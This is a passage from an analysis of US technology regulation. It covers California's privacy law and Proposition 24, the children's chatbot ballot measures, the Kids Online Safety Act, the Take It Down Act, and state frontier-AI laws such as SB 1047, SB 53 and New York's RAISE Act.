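Suppose a company sold the data of 10,000 people who had told it not to. The ballot measure would have let them sue for a total of at least $10 million, but the statute doesn't let them sue. Instead, the attorney general can seek up to $7,500 for each intentional violation. The total could in theory be larger, but the office needs enough staff to bring the case, and it can do so only if the company has ignored a warning.

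Consumers did gain some protections in the exchange. The statute covered smaller businesses, added the right to have data deleted, and required companies to get consent before selling data about anyone under 16.

The technology industry won on enforcement in California's privacy law, which may have mattered more to it than any other change it sought, but it lost on much of the rest. Four days before the vote, the trade group representing Facebook and Google was still circulating a long list of changes it wanted, including a narrower definition of personal information, protection for arbitration clauses, and no compulsory opt-out button on company homepages. The final statute kept a broad definition and the opt-out link, and it voided contracts in which consumers signed away their rights. A Wired article, excerpted in PogoWasRight's *Why California's Privacy Law Won't Hurt Facebook or Google*,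 therefore overstated the two companies' influence when it argued that they had shaped the law to suit themselves.

### Why privacy groups kept their distance

Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, supported the compromise and had been ready to campaign for the ballot measure. The better-known organisations were less enthusiastic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought a ballot measure was a poor way to write a complicated law, because outsiders can do little to improve it before the vote and legislators can do little to correct it afterwards. The substitute bill gave advocates little more say, since the deadline left them only days to comment. EFF (2018) called the statute "well-intentioned but flawed". It wanted companies to obtain consent before collecting data and consumers to be able to sue over any violation.

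At the press conference after the signing, Mactaggart thanked Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California for helping to craft the bill. That night, Ozer said in a statement that the law "utterly fails" to provide the protection the public had demanded (IAPP, *California passes landmark privacy legislation*, 2018).

These groups cared a great deal about private lawsuits, which Mactaggart traded away in about a week. If they had been full partners, he would probably have needed their consent, and the deadline might have passed before they gave it. USCAP, which required consensus, took two years to agree on a plan.

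### Defending the law and going back to the voters

When Mactaggart, Ross and Arney accepted a statute, they also accepted that the legislature could change it. Both sides tried to do so in the 18 months before it took effect. AB 873 would have narrowed the definition of personal information (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 873*, 2019), and AB 1760 would have required companies to get people's consent before sharing their data. Neither became law. The veto points that usually help opponents of regulation now protected the Act. A trade group for Google, Facebook and Amazon spent nearly $176,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in a single quarter, according to EFF, yet *Californians* (Goldman, 2020) found that most of the amendments died and the rest changed little. Eric Goldman, a law professor and critic of the Act, was writing to oppose a new ballot measure, so he had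 no reason to favor the Act's defenders.

Mactaggart was still worried. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that companies were avoiding the rules by signing contracts that called data recipients service providers, or by sharing data instead of selling it, and that he thought the attorney general's office was too small to police them. Hertzberg, who had persuaded him to bargain in 2018, now urged him to write another measure and take it to a vote.

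The result was Proposition 24, on the ballot in November 2020. It extended the law to the sharing of data, created a state agency to enforce it, and let the legislature amend it only to serve its purpose of protecting privacy. Mactaggart had put $5.5 million into the measure by October. Ross led the opposition (CalMatters, 2020), and the ACLU, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of California also opposed it. EFF took no side. Opponents objected that companies could still charge people more for refusing to have their data sold, and one of them argued in Media Alliance's *Prop. 24 actually pokes holes in data privacy protections* (2020) that the measure would override stronger privacy laws in future.

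The large technology companies largely stayed out of the fight over Proposition 24. Mactaggart said this was because they were fighting antitrust cases and could not risk being seen spending money against privacy. The Verge Today (2020) reported 56 percent support with about two-thirds of the vote counted, and the measure passed. Privacy groups could split over it without stopping it because none of them controlled a veto point.

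The California law also made a federal one harder to pass. Businesses wanted Congress to replace state privacy laws with a single standard. A 2021 bill from Representative Suzan DelBene would have preempted stronger state laws and barred private lawsuits, according to a summary by the American Inns of Court (2021). In July 2022 a House committee voted 53–2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have preempted most state privacy laws. Both no votes came from California Democrats. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, another Californian, then declined to bring the bill to the floor because it did not match her state's protections. The bill also faced an obstacle in the Senate, where the chair of the Commerce Committee thought its enforcement was too weak. But California's law had given the state's large congressional delegation a law to defend, and preemption divided Congress again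 when it considered blocking state AI laws.

### Children and AI chatbots

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, tried Mactaggart's method to get AI regulated. It had sponsored a bill on children's use of chatbots, which lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. It then filed a ballot measure with similar provisions.

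In December OpenAI filed its own ballot measure. It largely repeated a law that Newsom had just signed. That law requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Under the terms of each measure, the one with more yes votes would win, so a mild measure with a well-funded campaign could have cancelled a strict one. Critics called OpenAI's move manipulative, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

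The two sponsors merged their measures on 9 January 2026. The new text required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits, and stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. It dropped bans on smartphones in schools and on letting minors use chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation.

Mactaggart had given up his measure and got a law in return on the same day. Common Sense Media weakened its measure and gained OpenAI as a partner, but their campaign still needed 546,651 signatures, about 50% more than in 2018, and then a majority of the vote in November. The deal did remove the risk that OpenAI would spend heavily against the measure. That risk was real, since Uber, Lyft and other companies had spent $200 million in 2020 on a successful measure that exempted them from a state employment law.

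More than two dozen other advocacy groups, including Encode AI and the Center for Humane Technology, asked OpenAI to withdraw the merged measure while legislators worked on a bill. In a letter reported by Decrypt, they said the measure defined harm too narrowly and restricted families' right to sue, the same right Mactaggart had conceded. A critic quoted by LAist warned that changing the measure later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which is a serious drawback for a technology that changes every few months. Even Senator Steve Padilla, who had written the chatbot law and called the merger a breakthrough, thought the legislature should handle the matter.

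The merged measure seems never to have gone to voters. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed several laws to protect children from social media and chatbots (Austin, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). The laws include penalties for technology companies that harm children (Education Week, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026).

A ballot threat is harder to credit for these laws than for the 2018 Act, which was explicitly conditional on the ballot measure's withdrawal. Legislators had other reasons to act in 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him, and his mother appeared with two legislators on the day of the signing. Common Sense Media said that one of the new laws, on addictive features in social media, had passed both chambers without a no vote.

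### When a ballot threat works

Advocates can use this method only where citizens can put a law on the ballot. About half of US states allow it, and there is no federal equivalent. California also lets sponsors withdraw a measure after it has qualified. Without that rule, Mactaggart could still have gone to the voters, but he could not have offered to withdraw his qualified measure in exchange for legislation.

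Sponsors also need several million dollars to gather signatures, and enough money or public support to make a win in November plausible. A sponsor who clearly cannot afford a campaign will get a poor offer, even with all the required signatures.

Finally, voters have to like the proposal and understand it quickly. Mactaggart's main demand fit on a button reading "Do Not Sell My Personal Information", and the Facebook scandal had just shown people why they might want such a button. Protecting children from chatbots is about as easy to explain. The frontier bill in the earlier example is harder to explain, and its advocate would want to see good polling before paying for signatures. The developers could also respond with a milder measure, as OpenAI did, and they could afford to advertise it.

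## The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give social media companies a legal duty to design their products with reasonable care for children. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders never allowed a vote on it. KOSA's supporters had a far broader coalition than Mactaggart, who got a privacy law with two partners and a ballot measure that could bypass the legislature, but they had no way around the Speaker.

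### The duty of care

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the bill in 2022. It would give platforms a duty of care, similar to a shopkeeper's duty to take reasonable steps to stop customers slipping on a wet floor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the current Senate version would require platforms to take reasonable care when creating design features to prevent certain harms to minors, including sexual exploitation, eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and depression or anxiety related to compulsive use.

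Suppose an app's engineers find that when a 14-year-old watches one dieting video, the feed then shows them dozens more, and that this makes eating disorders more likely. If the company did nothing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take it to court. The company might comply by changing how its feed works for teenagers, but it would not have to stop them from searching for dieting videos.

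Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, argued that design and content cannot be separated like this. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), he said that endless scrolling through Shakespeare or algebra problems would harm nobody, so the harm must come from the content. He predicted that companies afraid of lawsuits would hide anything that might make a teenager anxious, such as news about war or climate change. His argument works well for recommendations but less well for features such as late-night notifications, which can keep a child awake whatever their content.

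### Who supported it

The bill's best-known advocates were parents whose children had died after bullying, sexual extortion or other harm online. By December 2024 one mother was on her 14th lobbying trip to the Capitol, according to The Washington Times (2024). Paediatricians, the Eating Disorders Coalition and youth groups such as Design It For Us supported the bill too. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, also lists conservative supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and Concerned Women for America.

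The technology industry was divided. Microsoft and Elon Musk's X lobbied openly for the bill while Meta and Google quietly opposed it, according to techyes' *Kids online safety act parent advocates* (2024). Microsoft depends much less than Meta on teenagers' use of social media, so Yandle might have called it a bootlegger. But the bill also covers online games, so it would apply to Minecraft, which Microsoft owns.

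The issue received a lot of public attention. At a televised Senate hearing in January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised to parents holding photographs of their children.

### The changes that divided LGBTQ groups

More than 90 organisations, including the ACLU and several national LGBTQ groups, signed a letter against the bill in November 2022 (Common Dreams, 2022). They feared that state attorneys general would use the bill to remove material about gender and sexuality. The Heritage Foundation made this fear more credible by saying openly that it wanted to use such bills to restrict transgender content. Heritage's reason for joining the coalition therefore discouraged other groups from joining.

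Blumenthal met the national LGBTQ groups and rewrote parts of the bill. The 19th's *Why some LGBTQ groups oppose the current Kids Online Safety Act* (2024) describes the main changes:

- The duty of care now applied to design features, not to any content on a platform.
- A short list of conditions replaced a reference to every disorder in the psychiatric manual, which includes gender dysphoria.
- "Narcotics" replaced "illegal drugs", a term that could have covered puberty blockers in states that ban them for minors.
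- State attorneys general could no longer enforce the duty of care, though they could still enforce other parts of the bill.

In February 2024 seven national groups, including GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, wrote that they would not oppose the new draft, though they did not endorse it. More than 20 other LGBTQ groups remained opposed, many of them in states whose legislatures were already restricting transgender people's rights. The director of Freedom Oklahoma said the national groups had overlooked what was happening in those states. The ACLU and EFF also stayed opposed, because they objected mainly to the duty of care itself.

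The last of these changes left the FTC, which then had a Democratic majority, as the only enforcer of the duty of care. House Republican leaders later cited the FTC's power as one of their two main reasons for opposing the bill.

### The Senate vote and the House leaders

By February 2024 the bill had 62 Senate co-sponsors, enough to end debate. Paul and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, still prevented the Senate from passing it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, then gave the bill several days of floor time. The Senate passed it on 30 July, together with a children's privacy bill. Paul, Wyden and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, voted no.

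Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, largely controlled which bills reached the House floor. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Taps Ties to GOP Lawmakers to Stall Child Safety Bill* (2024) reports that he signalled he would block a vote unless key provisions changed. The bill's lead Republican sponsor narrowed the duty to material promoting dangerous acts likely to cause death, serious injury or serious emotional disturbance. A House committee approved a weakened version in September, and Democrats complained that it gutted the bill. Scalise and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, still wanted more concessions.

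Conservatives who opposed KOSA worried mainly about who would enforce it. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline Republicans, feared that companies would suppress anti-abortion material to avoid trouble with the FTC. Students for Life Action, an anti-abortion group, asked senators to vote no for a similar reason.

Supporters kept pushing for the bill until December. Thirty-one state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders, the Senate sponsors published a revised text with Musk's backing, and Donald Trump Jr. called on House Republicans to pass it. Axios' *Johnson shuts down effort to pass kids online safety bill this year* (2024) reported that Johnson said he wanted to get the bill right and would work on it with the incoming Trump administration.

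Nobody knows how the House would have voted. A Republican aide told Axios (*House leadership punts kids online safety to next year*, 2024) that the bill would pass if leaders allowed a vote, but the leaders said it lacked the support. House members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a petition, but reaching that number would have required some Republicans to defy their leaders publicly.

### The weaker House bill

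Blumenthal and Blackburn reintroduced KOSA in May 2025 with the support of both parties' Senate leaders. They added a clause to stop the government from using the duty of care against speech that the First Amendment protects. In November, House Republicans released a draft that had no duty of care and would have blocked states from making or enforcing related laws. A House committee approved a successor, the KIDS Act, in March 2026 with no Democratic votes.

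The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then negotiated a compromise. It added privacy protections for minors and changed the preemption clause so that states could pass stricter laws. The House approved it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, 11 more than the two-thirds majority required by the fast procedure leaders had used.

| | Senate's KOSA (2026) | KOSA section of the House's KIDS Act (2026) |
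|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in designing features | Reasonable policies, practices and procedures |
| Harms covered | Those in the House bill, plus eating and substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and some depression and anxiety | Severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, tobacco, alcohol, gambling and financial deception |
| Services covered | Social media, online games, messaging and video streaming | Mainly social media |
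| Are stricter state laws allowed? | Yes | Yes |
| Progress by December 2026 | Approved by a Senate committee | Passed by the House |

Under the House bill, the company with the dieting videos would have no general duty to prevent eating disorders, but it would have to let users limit features that encourage compulsive use. Blumenthal called the compromise "dead in the Senate" a week before the vote, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Blackburn, who also hoped to pass KOSA through a deal with the White House on state AI laws, said the duty of care was essential.

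The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA without opposition on 5 August. On 30 September, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Paul objected again. The bill had about 75 co-sponsors, more than enough to end debate. But a regular vote would have taken floor time, and the House would still have had to pass it. On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general endorsed the Senate version.

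By early December Congress had enacted neither bill. Both will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, as Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* notes. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Johnson and Scalise will no longer decide what the House votes on. But Pallone also opposed the Senate bill in 2024 because he thought LGBTQ children might lose access to helpful content.

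### Did lobbying stop it?

Meta and Google spent nearly $90 million on lobbying over three years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the Parents Television and Media Council's *Big Tech Pours $90 Million to Fight Against Online Child Protection* (2024). That total covers many subjects besides KOSA. The spending alone also can't explain why the bill stalled in the House, since the same companies lobbied the Senate and lost by 88 votes.

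The companies had better connections to the House leaders. Bloomberg Law found that Scalise had raised $198,000 from the political action committees of Amazon, Google and Meta since 2011, more than anyone else in the House Republican leadership. That is about $15,000 a year, a small sum for such a prolific fundraiser. Access may have mattered more than money. Scalise's former director of floor operations was lobbying against the bill for clients including Google, and he sent conservative members a memo warning it would censor anti-abortion material. Meanwhile, Democratic lobbyists for the industry circulated a letter saying the bill would censor pro-LGBTQ material.

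The parents, by contrast, said they could not get meetings with Johnson or Scalise, though Johnson's office said it had met KOSA advocates at least 20 times in six months. Issue One, an advocacy group that supported the bill, spent tens of thousands of dollars on advertisements in Louisiana, the home state of both men. Meta announced a $10 billion data centre there that December, but even Issue One's account, The Reform Compass' *Unflinching Hope*, says the data centre's influence on the bill is unclear.

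Lobbying probably made it easier for the leaders to refuse. The companies could lose almost the entire Senate and still block the bill by persuading Johnson and Scalise, who controlled the House schedule. But nothing in this record shows that the two would have supported the bill without the lobbying.

### Were the free speech objections sincere?

Many opponents were clearly sincere in their objections. The ACLU had opposed the bill since 2022, and Paul and Wyden voted against it when doing so was plainly unpopular. The legal question is also real. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that courts have treated some limits on platform design as restrictions on speech and others as ordinary regulation.

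The House leaders' motives are harder to judge. Advocates complained that Johnson kept changing his objections and never proposed specific wording, which his aides denied. In 2026 the leaders allowed a vote on the KIDS Act, even though the ACLU and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression opposed that bill on free speech grounds too. They were evidently willing to pass a bill that free speech groups disliked, provided it had no duty of care. This is equally consistent with a sincere belief that the duty of care was the real threat to speech and with deference to the industry, which disliked both bills but seemed to prefer the House's.

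### Did the coalition refuse a reasonable deal?

In 2024, supporters narrowed the bill several times, and the leaders turned down each version. But in 2026 the sponsors rejected a House-passed bill that would have required parental controls, independent audits and new privacy protections. Fifteen children's and medical groups supported that bill, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), so the wider movement was divided about whether to settle.

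The sponsors and their allies feared that a weak federal standard would be worse than none. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, said such a standard could help companies get lawsuits dismissed. The text only partly supports her argument, because it expressly preserves state product liability law and any state law that protects minors more strongly.

The coalition could also wait, because states were passing their own laws and, in August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement with the states worth up to about $17 billion, subject to court approval.

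So the refusal to compromise helps explain the deadlock of 2026 but not the defeat of 2024. The coalition's breadth does not seem to have caused the refusal, because the two lead sponsors insisted on the duty of care while some of the children's groups were ready to accept less.

### The Take It Down Act

While KOSA was stalled, Congress passed a narrower law on online harm. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, the House passed it 409–2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The removal rules took effect a year later.

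The Take It Down Act requires much less of companies than KOSA would. A victim identifies an image and the platform deletes it, so nobody has to decide whether a recommendation system caused a teenager's depression. Meta, which had opposed KOSA, supported the new law. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, and she had far more influence with House Republican leaders than the parents did.

Free speech concerns did not stop this bill, though EFF and other groups warned that people could abuse its removal process to take down lawful material. House Republicans had objected to the FTC's role in KOSA, but they accepted it as the enforcer of the removal rules. By then Trump controlled the White House and Republicans led the FTC, so House Republicans had less reason to fear the agency would censor conservatives.

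A narrow bill was not guaranteed to pass, however. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that the House had still not taken it up by mid-November. Supporters of another narrow bill, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms, had got it included in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. House leaders would find the defence bill much harder to ignore.

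## State laws on frontier AI from SB 1047 onward

In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to guard against catastrophes involving their most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. New York and Illinois then passed laws based on it.

### What SB 1047 required

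Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. The harms it addressed included mass deaths from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that no model advanced enough to cause such harms was yet known to exist.

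Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, sets out the version that reached the governor. Among other things, a developer would have had to:

- take reasonable care to prevent its models from causing or enabling a critical harm
- write a safety and security protocol and publish it with redactions
- assess each model before using or releasing it, and put safeguards in place
- be able to shut down any covered model it controlled
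- hire an outside auditor every year

The duty of reasonable care would have exposed developers to lawsuits even if they had fully followed their own published plans. If criminals had used a model to black out a city, for example, the attorney general could have argued that the developer's tests were careless.

The bill also protected whistleblowers and required developers to report safety incidents and operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. It included plans for a public cluster called CalCompute for researchers and start-ups.

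### Who supported and opposed it

Three organisations sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for a research nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks; Economic Security California Action, which wanted to hold large technology companies accountable; and Encode Justice, a youth group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, as did some unions and smaller technology companies.

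The coalition grew much broader as SB 1047 neared the governor. The Verge reported that the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Latino Community Foundation, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. On 24 September, more than 125 people in entertainment published a letter urging Newsom to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). Generative AI had affected performers mainly through fake pornography and the threat of digital replicas taking their work. The bill addressed neither, so the actors' support broadened the coalition without adding to its demands.

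Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, along with the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations. They argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not how companies develop it. OpenAI added that national security risks were a federal matter. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who also invests in start-ups, objected in a KQED story that young companies would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

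Some academics worried about the bill's effect on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University argued that developers would not build on a model that its maker might have to shut down. The Assembly committee replied that the shutdown requirement applied only to models the original developer still controlled.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Nancy Pelosi criticised it too. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight, wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the tests and standards the bill relied on were not ready. They had defended California's privacy law against federal preemption, but they thought Congress should handle this subject. They did like the bill's public reporting, whistleblower protections and CalCompute.

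### What the amendments bought

Wiener tried to reduce the opposition by weakening the bill. In July 2024 Anthropic, another frontier developer, proposed changes that would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused but reduce enforcement before any harm occurred. Wiener adopted several of these changes the next month. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reports that he dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the penalty for perjury. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", while the earlier text had required "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk.

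Wiener gave up a good deal in the amendments and won hesitant support from Anthropic (2024), which then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed. Russell Wald, deputy director of Li's institute at Stanford, said the amendments were more about appearances than substance, while some advocates complained that Wiener had watered the bill down.

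The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 before the Assembly took it up, then approved the amended version 29–9, so opposition in the Senate grew despite the concessions. Twenty-nine votes was still more than two-thirds of the 40-seat Senate, enough there to override a veto, but the legislature had not overridden one in decades, so the decision was effectively Newsom's alone.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought the bill should have distinguished high-risk uses from ordinary ones, and that any rules should rest on evidence about how AI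 was developing.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi did not believe Newsom's complaint that the bill left out small models, because Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. He suspected that the real reason was lobbying, worries about the state's economy or Newsom's presidential ambitions, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had got its way. He had no direct evidence of Newsom's motives. But Newsom later signed SB 53, which also applies only to developers of very large models and reserves its main duties for those with high revenues. That supports thezvi's first point, since narrow coverage can hardly have been Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. Newsom's demand for more evidence fits his later behaviour better.

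### The working group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that Li would help lead the state's work on AI safeguards with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their working group's final report, issued in June 2025, found growing evidence that AI could contribute to hacking, biological attacks and a loss of human control. It recommended that companies disclose how they manage these risks and report serious incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers.

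The report did not endorse any bill, but Wiener used it as the basis for SB 53. The bill's sponsors wrote a letter matching its provisions to the report's recommendations one by one. They also pointed out that the bill required little beyond what the large developers were already doing voluntarily.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. It does not set a minimum standard for the plan, so a developer that published a weak testing plan and followed it would have complied even if its model later helped black out a city.

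| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
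| Largest fine | 10 percent of a model's development cost, then 30 percent (June 2024 draft) | $1 million per violation |
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Encode |
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsement |
| Known opponents | Google, Meta, OpenAI, trade associations, some academics, members of Congress | Mainly trade and business associations |

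For a model that cost $200 million to develop, the fines in the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 could have reached $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. SB 53's $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company with the law's full duties. But the attorney general can seek that fine just for a company breaking its own plan, while the final version of SB 1047 allowed civil penalties only in limited circumstances, such as when someone had actually been harmed.

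Late amendments weakened SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept confidential companies' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally.

### Who changed sides

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. It said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described Anthropic as the first large AI company to support the bill. Anthropic broke with its industry's trade associations, as Philip Morris did when it supported tobacco regulation. If the sponsors were right that the large developers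 were already doing most of what SB 53 required, Anthropic also had less to lose from it than from SB 1047.

Li opposed SB 1047 but later led the report behind its successor, SB 53. Opponents of SB 53 could then no longer easily claim that the state's leading experts thought such rules were premature, though Li's role in the report does not mean she endorsed the bill.

The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) listed 48 supporters of SB 53, among them the state's labour federation, an ironworkers' council, children's advocates, AI start-ups and several groups concerned with human extinction. It listed eight opponents, all trade or business associations. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group that objected, still complained of vague definitions and "hypothetical risks". The narrower bill did not satisfy the organised opponents, though fewer prominent people publicly sided with them.

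The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, but the Assembly's amendments in September added most of the bill's current duties on developers. An early tally of the later Assembly vote was 45–7. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### Which change mattered most

The coalitions behind SB 1047 and SB 53 were too similar to explain why only SB 53 became law. Two of the three sponsors were the same, and unions and AI safety groups supported both bills. SB 1047 had the more famous supporters. Junk found that diverse coalitions tend to do better when many lobbyists are active, but SB 1047 had a diverse coalition on a heavily lobbied issue and was vetoed.

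Anthropic's firmer support may have helped SB 53, particularly with a governor who worried about driving the industry away. But that support came when the bill was almost finished, so it cannot have done much to shape the text or win the early votes.

SB 53's narrower demands probably mattered more. It kept the reporting, whistleblower protections and CalCompute that Lofgren and Eshoo had praised in SB 1047, and dropped the duty of care and the shutdown requirement. Narrowing alone was not enough, since Wiener had also narrowed SB 1047. The difference was that in 2024 he made concessions with Anthropic's requests in mind, while in 2025 he took his provisions from a report Newsom had commissioned. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had also helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Schumer similarly bargained with Manchin over the 2022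 climate law because Manchin could block it.

It is hard to separate the experts' influence from the effect of narrower demands, because the experts recommended roughly this kind of bill. They may have persuaded Newsom, or their report may have given him a respectable reason to sign a bill he was already willing to accept. He chose the group's leaders, one of whom had opposed SB 1047.

The federal threat to state laws probably mattered least in California. Newsom wrote in his 2024 veto message that California might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. Congress considered and dropped a ban on state AI laws in the summer of 2025, which may have made the state keener to act while it could. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws came only in December 2025, after SB 53 was law.

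### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a stronger bill than SB 53, without first agreeing on the terms with Governor Kathy Hochul. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. Encode and parents' groups campaigned for the bill, and technology companies lobbied against it.

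In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul sent back the bill with its text crossed out and replaced by a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Industry lobbyists had argued that companies needed uniform rules across states. Anyone who wanted a weaker bill in New York could now propose California's law instead.

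New York governors can bargain in this way through chapter amendments. The governor signs a bill after legislative leaders promise to pass a second one that changes it. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, no law compels the legislature to keep the promise, but it always has. Hochul has demanded such changes to about one in seven bills sent to her.

City & State (2025) reports that Hochul at first treated her version as a best offer, which the sponsors could not accept. They eventually won some changes, mainly to the incident-reporting rules. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Hochul signed the act on 19 December, the same month as Trump's executive order, and signed the promised amendments in March 2026 after the state Senate had passed them 58–1.

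Bores said that the sponsors had "raised the floor" for AI safety laws, while the New York Law Journal (2025) judged that the act went no further in substance than SB 53. Both exaggerate a little. The act's shorter deadline would help officials respond to an emergency, but it matters much less than the provisions Hochul removed.

### The Utah bill

The federal threat had a much clearer effect in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The bill also covered serious incidents and whistleblowers. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation in Utah?* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, pointed out to conservative readers that the bill would not have created an agency or let private citizens sue.

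On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's lawmakers a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo gave no legal argument and proposed no amendments. The opposition surprised some observers because, as Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) notes, Trump's executive order had suggested it would spare state laws on child safety.

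Parents who supported the bill replied that the officials had been unwilling to meet families or discuss the bill's merits (quoted in News From The States, *White House blocks Utah AI bill*). Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader in the state House, still moved to set the bill aside, and Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that it never received a final vote.

HB 286 had modest requirements, a Republican sponsor and the support of parents, so its failure can't be explained by extreme demands or a lack of sympathetic supporters. The White House has no formal power over a state bill, but the legislators it had to persuade belonged to the president's party. A memo from Trump's staff would have carried much less weight with Hochul or Newsom, who are Democrats.

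### Illinois and the return of audits

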